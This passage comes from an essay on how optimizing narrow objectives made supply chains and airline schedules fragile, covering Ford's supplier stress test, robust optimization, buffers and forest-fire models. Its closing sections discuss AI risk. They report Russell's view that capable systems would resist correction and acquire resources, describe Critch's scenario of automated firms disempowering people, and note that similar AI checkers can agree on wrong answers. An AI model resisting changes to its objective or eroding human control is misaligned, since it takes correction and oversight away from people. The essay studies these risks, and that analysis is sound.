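For each site, the model sets output to zero for the whole recovery time. An optimizer then looks for the best response, such as moving stock, using other suppliers or idling some plants. In the version that measures lost profit, the optimizer minimizes Σ f_j l_j, where l_j is the number of vehicles of type j that Ford fails to build and f_j is the profit on each. The result is the smallest loss possible for Ford if that site failed.

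A simple case needs no solver. Take a plant that builds 1,000 cars a day and earns $2,000 on each.

| Part | Cost per car | Sets in stock | Backup supply per day | Time to survive | Time to recover | Cars lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | $600 | 2,000 | 0 | 2 days | 5 days | 3,000 |
| Sensor | $2 | 10,000 | 500 | 20 days | 56 days | 18,000 |
| Bolts | $1 | 90,000 | 0 | 90 days | 30 days | 0 |

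If the sensor supplier fails, the plant is short of 500 sensors a day, so its stock of 10,000 lasts 20 days. For the remaining 36 days it can build only half its cars, and it loses production of 18,000 cars, worth $36 million in profit. A purchasing department that monitors its most expensive suppliers would focus on the seat supplier rather than the sensor supplier.

The stress test first estimates what a company would lose if a supplier closed, and considers the likelihood of a closure later. A plant without sensors loses the same number of cars whether a fire, a flood or a strike closed the supplier, and the remedies are often the same too. Traditional risk analysis starts with the likelihood, which nobody can estimate well for rare events. Ford's managers also thought that assessing more than 4,000 sites this way would take two or three years, by which time the results would be out of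 date.

Often the company doesn't need a precise probability of failure. Covering the gap in the example takes another 18,000 sensors, which cost $36,000. If holding stock costs a quarter of its value each year, the extra sensors cost $9,000 a year to hold and would prevent a $36 million loss if the supplier failed. They are worth holding if the chance of failure in a given year is above one in 4,000, and few managers would trust a supplier to be more reliable than that. Another 3,000 sets of seats would cost $450,000 a year to hold and prevent a $6 million loss, so they are worth holding only if the annual chance of failure is above 7.5 percent. The company does have to estimate the probability in cases like this, but for far fewer suppliers than it started with.

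Ford's results were much like the example. Of 4,534 supplier sites, 2,773 would have caused no loss if disrupted at the time of the analysis, and 408 would have caused very large losses. The size of the loss did not correlate with how much Ford spent at the site. One of the hidden risks was a cheap sensor that the purchasing team had given little attention. Ford was also closely monitoring more than 400 sites that posed hardly any risk.

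The test can justify removing slack as well as adding it. Ford could survive a disruption at some sites for almost a year, and Supply Chain Digest reports that Simchi-Levi saw this as a chance to reduce inventory and share the savings with suppliers. Reducing inventory is reasonable if the recovery times are right, but suppliers tend to underestimate them. Ford therefore calculated survival times first, since these depend mostly on its own data, and questioned suppliers closely only where the margin was small.

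Recovering from a stoppage can take far longer than the stoppage itself. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) describes work with the parts maker Denso that found recovery from a ten-day interruption at a chip-wafer plant could take six to twelve months. A lack of spare capacity could explain recovery times this long. If normal demand takes up 95 percent of a plant's capacity, the plant can catch up by only about 5 percent of a day's demand each day, so ten lost days take about 190 days to make up. At 97 percent, they take about 320.

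The method also produced one good prediction. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague estimated when companies would run out of Chinese parts and predicted that factory closures in the United States and Europe would peak in mid-March, which is when news reports of closures began to multiply. This account comes from Purdue, which now employs Simchi-Levi. Two years later he was seeing a "flood of interest" from companies, according to MIT News.

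Ford's analysis disrupted one site at a time. The model can disrupt several at once, but only in combinations that someone thinks to test. It also assumes that the company responds optimally, with no significant delays or costs from rerouting parts, so it tends to understate losses. Southwest's experience in 2022 shows how much worse a real response can be. Ford still had to halve its output in the second quarter of 2021. It is unclear how far the company had acted on the test's results for chips, but knowing about an exposure is of limited use when nearly every alternative supplier is at capacity.

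### Robust optimization and the budget of uncertainty

A third correction changes the optimizer itself. An optimal plan usually meets its constraints with no margin, because any margin would cost money, so small errors in the data can make the plan violate them. Lecture slides from Stanford University give an example from a standard test problem called PILOT4. If the figures in one constraint are wrong by up to 0.1 percent, the optimal plan can miss the required level by 450 percent of that level. When the errors were random, the plan violated the constraint in half of 1,000 simulations.

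Robust optimization instead looks for the cheapest plan that works for every outcome in a chosen range, called the uncertainty set. Planning for everything to go wrong at once is very expensive, however. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budget of uncertainty, written Γ, which limits how many quantities can take their worst values together. If a constraint requires Σ a_i x_i ≤ b, and each a_i could exceed its expected value by up to d_i, the robust version is

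Σ a_i x_i + (sum of the Γ largest values of d_i x_i) ≤ b,

with each a_i at its expected value. Setting Γ to zero ignores uncertainty, and setting it to the number of uncertain quantities protects against all of them at once.

For example, a warehouse supplies 100 shops, each of which expects to sell 100 units but could sell anywhere from 60 to 140. The warehouse needs 10,000 units for expected demand, plus 40 for each of the Γ shops in the budget. If demand at each shop is independent and symmetrical around 100, Bertsimas and Sim's result shows that the chance of running short is at most e^(−Γ²/200).

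| Budget (Γ) | Stock | Cost of protection | Highest possible chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,800 | 8% more stock | 14% |
| 30 | 11,200 | 12% more stock | 1.1% |
| 40 | 11,600 | 16% more stock | 0.03% |
| 100 | 14,000 | 40% more stock | None within the set |

A budget of 30 costs less than a third as much as full protection and leaves at most a 1.1 percent chance of a shortage. The real chance is usually much lower, because the limit covers every symmetric distribution within the range.

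A small reserve protects the warehouse only if the shops' surprises partly cancel out, which they don't in a panic. If all 100 shops sell 140 units, a warehouse with a budget of 30 is short by 2,800. If demand doubles, as it did for toilet paper, even the warehouse with full protection is 6,000 units short, because its planners assumed that no shop would ever sell more than 140. Both plans are optimal for their uncertainty sets, but planners can't tell from either calculation that the set is wrong.

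Toyota's chip reserve works like a simple robust plan. It covers every stoppage up to a chosen length, without estimating how likely one is, but a stoppage as long as the Nexperia dispute would exhaust it. Robust optimization therefore helps with uncertainty planners can bound, but people still choose the bounds. A manager under pressure to cut stock can shrink the range or the budget and still describe the plan as robust.

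### Whether firms kept their extra stock

Evidence on buffers since 2022 is patchy, partly because company accounts don't show whether a firm held extra stock for protection or because it misjudged demand. RetailWire's *Has ‘just-in-case’ replaced ‘just-in-time’ inventory management?* (January 2022) reported that Carol Tomé, chief executive of the delivery company UPS, said companies were thinking about "just in case" inventory. But two months earlier, many companies had told The Wall Street Journal that they expected to return to their pre-pandemic stock levels once conditions were normal.

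Large retailers soon had more stock than they wanted, and by the summer of 2022 Target and Walmart were cancelling orders. US firms' stocks of inputs seem to have stayed higher for longer, since Dunn and Leibovici still saw a move away from just-in-time in August 2023. Carmakers' stocks of basic chips seem much smaller, judging by Honda's plant stoppage in late 2025 and suppliers' accounts of little restocking in July 2026. These reports make it doubtful that the 2021 shortages permanently changed how much stock most carmakers hold. They cover different products, so they don't show that firms in general have returned to lean inventories.

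The running cost of buffer stock is easy to see. One retail analyst in RetailWire's discussion put it at 20 to 30 percent of the stock's value each year, including capital, storage, handling and insurance. In Ortiz's data, lean firms hold less stock than ordinary manufacturers, and the gap equals 4.9 percent of annual sales. At the analyst's rate, a lean firm that closed this gap would spend about 1 to 1.5 percent of its sales every year on the extra stock. If its operating margin is 10 percent, that is about a tenth of its profit or more.

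The benefit of a buffer comes rarely, and often to somebody else. If the chance of a serious disruption is 10 percent each year, a manager who removes the buffer and changes jobs after five years has a 59 percent chance of leaving before it is needed. Until then, the savings would appear in every annual review. In a survey by the software company Blue Yonder and the research firm RSR, retailers named metrics too focused on efficiency as the biggest internal obstacle to a better supply chain. Blue Yonder sells supply-chain software, so it benefits from such complaints, but the finding is consistent with the bonus schemes and utilization targets in the earlier cases. Another contributor to RetailWire's discussion expected just-in-time to return "as soon as some activist investor decides" that a company could free up money by cutting its inventory.

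The buffers that lasted had some protection from these pressures. Toyota's chip reserve is part of its arrangements with suppliers, so a purchasing manager can't easily run it down to improve one year's results. Taiwan requires its medical facilities to hold masks. The US mask factories that opened in 2020 had neither protection, and many struggled once imports became cheap again.

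## What the cases show about optimizing a narrow objective

Some AI safety researchers argue that a powerful optimizer with an incomplete objective will push whatever the objective omits to a harmful extreme. The logistics cases partly support this. IndiGo's pursuit of crew utilization and hospitals' tight mask budgets both reduced something the target left out. Many of the other failures had different causes, such as a poor forecast, faulty software or several firms competing for the same goods.

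### The omitted-variable argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of the argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), where he compared optimizing a narrow objective to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He argued that a system optimizing over n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those other variables.

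If a target counts flights and ignores reserve crews, moving a crew from reserve to a flight always scores as a gain, even though it leaves fewer crews in reserve. Logistics and AI share this approach to optimization. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the pursuit of a fixed, known objective the "standard model" of AI and notes that operations research, the field behind most inventory formulas, works the same way.

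Two online essays dispute how general the claim is. According to *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, the claim is less obvious when the objective asks only for ordinary values. For example, an airline has a reason to strip its reserves if it is told to fly as many duties as possible, but not if it is told to fly its usual 100. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only if the optimizer knows its environment perfectly. Amazon's trials give this some support, since its learned policy held more stock than the old rule once the simulator included late and incomplete deliveries. But uncertainty leads an optimizer to protect only what its objective counts. In Amazon's case that was its own profit, so similar uncertainty wouldn't lead a parts maker's policy to protect a customer's assembly line.

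### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the argument a mathematical form. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot changes the world on this person's behalf, but its objective includes only J of the attributes, where J < L. Limited resources impose the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s lists the level of every attribute and C increases with each of them. Every attribute has a minimum level. The robot keeps increasing the value of its objective until it reaches the maximum, or indefinitely if there is no maximum.

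If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute it does count, and score higher.

That may still be a good trade for the person, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it must be a bad one. Let U(s) be the person's utility. Suppose that for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or leaves the person's utility below u. Then, for any given level of utility, optimizing an incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below that level, provided that an omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This holds for every choice of the J attributes and every optimization method.

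The reserve crews from the section on airlines show the same pattern. Suppose an airline has 110 crews, and each scheduled crew has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable. Each duty the airline schedules is worth 1 unit, and each one left without a crew causes a loss of 10 units, mostly to passengers. The airline's target is crew utilization.

| Duties scheduled | Crews in reserve | Crew utilization | Average duties left uncovered | Value to airline and passengers |
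|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 15 | 86% | Almost 0 | 95 |
| 100 | 10 | 91% | 0.02 | 99.8 |
| 105 | 5 | 95% | 1.0 | 95 |
| 110 | 0 | 100% | 5.5 | 55 |

Raising utilization by cutting reserves helps at first, because 15 reserves are more than the airline needs. The best plan keeps eight. With fewer than eight, utilization continues to improve but the outcome gets worse, and a manager who sees only the third column can't tell when to stop cutting.

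The theorem fits real inventories less well in two respects. Reserves can't fall below zero, so the loss in the table has a limit, whereas the theorem's unlimited loss requires something that can keep getting worse. Most logistics objectives also underprice shortages rather than leaving them out, which makes buffers too small but doesn't eliminate them. The newsvendor who priced a shortage at 4 when the full harm was 99 still stocked 117 units, because running out cost the seller something.

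Utilization is a tempting target because it is useful up to a point. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that even a small reward for a means can lead an optimizer to abandon the end. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 100 but takes about 100 steps each time, an average of 1 per step. If a designer also gives 5 for each step spent at a useful halfway point, the best policy is to stay there forever. A purchasing department paid bonuses for low quoted prices is in a similar position, since cheap parts are a means to profitable production and a late part can stop the line.

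### Correcting the objective or limiting the optimizer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first forbids the robot to change any attribute its objective omits. Every gain on the objective is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. In the airline example, a rule that at least eight crews must stay in reserve would serve this purpose. The weakness, which they acknowledge, is that someone has to protect a large and partly unknown list of attributes. Organizations also tend to operate right at their limits, as IndiGo did with the legal maximum on pilots' hours.

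The second remedy lets the person replace the objective at regular intervals. At each review, the person chooses the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase takes up. At 95 duties, an extra duty has higher sensitivity than an extra reserve crew, but beyond 102 the reverse is true, so the airline should change its target at that point. The remedy also assumes that the robot is efficient, which rules out destroying one attribute for a negligible gain in another. Without that assumption, the safest choice in the model is to switch the robot off immediately.

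Under these conditions, utility rises at every step as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. With further assumptions about the shapes of U and C, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

Amazon's engineers did something like this in 2020 when they set its software to favour urgently needed goods. But the model assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world at each review, whereas an airline's reserve can shrink without its routine figures showing it.

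### Designs tuned to expected trouble

A system can become fragile even when its objective leaves nothing out. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Carlson and Doyle, shows this with a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. A spark lands on one square, and if a tree is there, it burns along with every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks usually land and wants to maximize the number of trees left after the fire. The best design has dense trees, with firebreaks concentrated where sparks are likely, and on average trees still cover more than 90 percent of the grid after a fire. Where sparks are rare, the design has large unbroken stands, and a single spark can burn a whole stand.

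The drawback is easier to see in a smaller forest. Suppose the west and east halves each hold 1,000 trees, and the owner can divide the forest into eight blocks in total. A fire burns one block, and nine in ten sparks land in the west.

| Layout | Average trees lost if 90% of sparks land in the west | Average trees lost if 90% land in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Six blocks in the west, two in the east | 200 | 467 |
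| Four blocks in each half | 250 | 250 |

The six-and-two layout is the best for the expected pattern of sparks, but it loses nearly twice as many trees as the even layout when that pattern reverses. The objective already counts every tree. If it weighted burnt trees a hundred times more heavily, six and two would still be the best layout, because every layout's loss would grow by the same factor. Counting the full loss from a failure therefore fixes an objective that omits some losses, but it doesn't fix this problem, which comes from the forecast of where fires will start.

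Optimized forests are also sensitive to flaws in their own design. One stray tree in a firebreak lets the fire through, while an extra tree in a randomly planted forest hardly matters. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers commonly respond by choosing a design with less than the highest yield, which lowers yield in ordinary conditions. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, similarly find that networks with linear dynamics can't maximize both performance and robustness. How much a firm must give up varies enormously, though, and a few months' supply of diodes would have cost carmakers very little.

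### When many firms trim their buffers

The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud offers a third explanation, in which no single firm's design is at fault. His *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) reviews a supply-chain model where shortages spread from firm to firm once inventories fall below a critical level. Just above that level, crises are extremely rare, so firms see little reason to hold so much stock, and competition pushes them to trim it. Their inventories fall towards the critical level together, and no firm can see the danger from its own accounts. Having enough alternative suppliers can remove the range of inventory levels at which shortages spread this way.

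A related model deals with delays. If B is the time buffer between tasks, the next task's delay is

new delay = max(latest incoming delay − B, 0) + fresh delay.

Suppose a flight needs an aircraft that is 40 minutes late and a crew that is 60 minutes late. With a 45-minute buffer it inherits 15 minutes of delay, and with a 20-minute buffer it inherits 40. If every flight waited for only one earlier flight, delays would not build up from one flight to the next as long as the average new delay was shorter than the buffer. A flight that needs both an aircraft and a crew has to wait for the later of the two, so it needs a longer buffer than that average suggests.

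*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) goes further, arguing that just-in-time policies and over-optimized timetables necessarily push a system towards a critical point. US inventories rose for about 15 years before the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with "necessarily". But Bouchaud calls self-organized criticality models only plausible scenarios, with "no smoking gun" in the data so far. He proposes adding an explicit measure of robustness to the objective, which would raise costs in normal times.

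### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | Closest explanation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2001 | Many firms interacting | Managers' assumption that growth would continue |
| Toyota, 2011 | Design tuned to expected trouble | A chipmaker too unprofitable to keep a spare line |
| Masks, 2020 | Omitted cost | A surge in use that caused most of the shortage |
| Toilet paper, 2020 | Design tuned to expected trouble | Shoppers stocking up |
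| Amazon, 2020 | Design tuned to expected trouble | Too few buildings, and no priority for essential goods |
| Southwest, 2022 | Weak software | A storm, late cancellations and poor communication |
| IndiGo, 2025 | Omitted cost, through a management target | A miscount of the pilots needed |
| AI ordering agents, 2026 | Poor optimization | Orders that amplified one another along the chain |

The omitted-variable argument fits the IndiGo case best. It only partly explains the mask shortage, since a fuller objective wouldn't have prevented the surge in demand or the export controls.

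Toyota in 2011 looks more like the forest, since it had prepared to lose parts that other suppliers could replace, but then lost one they couldn't. Carlson and Doyle's theory fits less well where people had foreseen the problem, as with the mask shortage and IndiGo's rest rules.

One missing function in Southwest's scheduling tool let a backlog spread through the whole network, much as a gap in a firebreak lets a fire spread. But optimization didn't cause this flaw, and any badly designed software can have one like it. Carlson and Doyle warn that it is hard to measure how much of a real system's behaviour comes from its design, and they don't present their forest model as a realistic model of anything.

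The AI agents fit the omitted-variable argument least well, because their objective in the typhoon experiment covered the costs of the whole chain and they still pursued it badly. A more capable agent would presumably have done better with the same objective, but in the airline table, greater capability would only bring reserves to zero sooner.

### Automated firms and the loss of human control

Some researchers extend the argument from one optimizer to a whole economy of them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a hypothetical example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers gradually let it run their staff. Firms that refuse fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, in a "production web" that no longer needs people. For a while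 people get plenty of cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realize that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, they depend too heavily on the companies to stop them, and production eventually uses up farmland, water and other things people need.

Critch varies the story by automating engineers before managers, or by letting banks keep pace with the companies, but the ending stays the same. He concludes that competitive pressure drives the outcome, whichever firm takes each step. He thinks making every AI system care about people would help, but society would probably also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

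*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and labour receives about 60 percent of output. If AI replaces most human work, people lose much of their income and bargaining power, along with their ability to correct institutions that drift away from what they want. The paper includes supply-chain decisions among those that firms will feel pressure to hand over to AI, since a company that insists on close human oversight could become uncompetitive. It adds that money can buy political influence, so governments may not be able to undo people's loss of economic power.

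One serious objection to the production web is that a fully automated firm can compete as hard as any other and still use its profits as its shareholders wish, so it isn't obvious at which step its human owners lose out. But this objection applies only to shareholders. IndiGo's owners and its stranded passengers wanted different things from its crew schedule, and Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who depend on their work for a living.

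*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios combine steady human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. The logistics cases give some reason to doubt that combination, because breakdowns interrupted the trend towards leaner operations. However, many of the buffers that firms added afterwards soon shrank again.

Firms can cut slack even without strong rivals. IndiGo dominated its market and still ran its crews close to the limit. Its dominance also made the problem harder to correct. India's reliance on one airline is the closest these cases come to the dependence in Critch's story, though the government could still penalize the airline.

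### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

An inventory solver can't resist correction. It returns a number, and an engineer can ignore that number or change the solver's objective. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, Russell expects any sufficiently capable system to try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy fails if the robot hinders changes to its objective. The logistics cases can't show how likely that is, because none of the optimizers in them were able to hinder such changes.

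Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose such a machine is considering whether to cut a reserve, and assigns a 60 percent chance to a gain of 10 for its owner and a 40 percent chance to a loss of 10. Making the cut without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. If the owner knows which outcome is true and can veto a bad cut, the average rises to 6, so the machine does better by allowing the veto. A machine that is certain the cut is worth 10 gains nothing from a veto. The newsvendor rule is like this second machine because it treats demand as uncertain but the cost of a shortage as certain.

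Logistics failures were also easy to see once they happened, because shelves were empty and passengers slept in airports. Failures of AI systems could be less obvious, particularly if firms use many copies of similar models to check each other's work. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when such agents share a weakness, they can all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence, and a human supervisor sees them agree. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem across a whole economy, where output grows quickly while people make a shrinking share of the decisions.

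Most of the harm was reversible, at least for the operators, who could sell surplus stock or resume their flights. Nurses who caught COVID-19 because they had no respirator are an exception. Recovery also depended on each optimizer controlling only one part of one business, so other suppliers, other airlines and governments could step in. In a production web, fewer outsiders would be able to do so.

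People's ability to take over by hand was already limited. Stitch Fix's stylists could compensate for its models in 2020, but Southwest's schedulers fell further behind when they worked by hand, and Amazon had too many products for people to try. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds only if an optimizer changes the world slowly relative to how fast people can correct it, and at Southwest a few days of bad weather broke a similar condition.

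More capable AI would make manual takeover harder by working faster and by removing the reason to train people for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in workers' skills once they believe AI will soon replace those workers. Staff who could run a schedule without the software are a form of slack, like safety stock, and a firm that looks only at the cost of slack will cut both.
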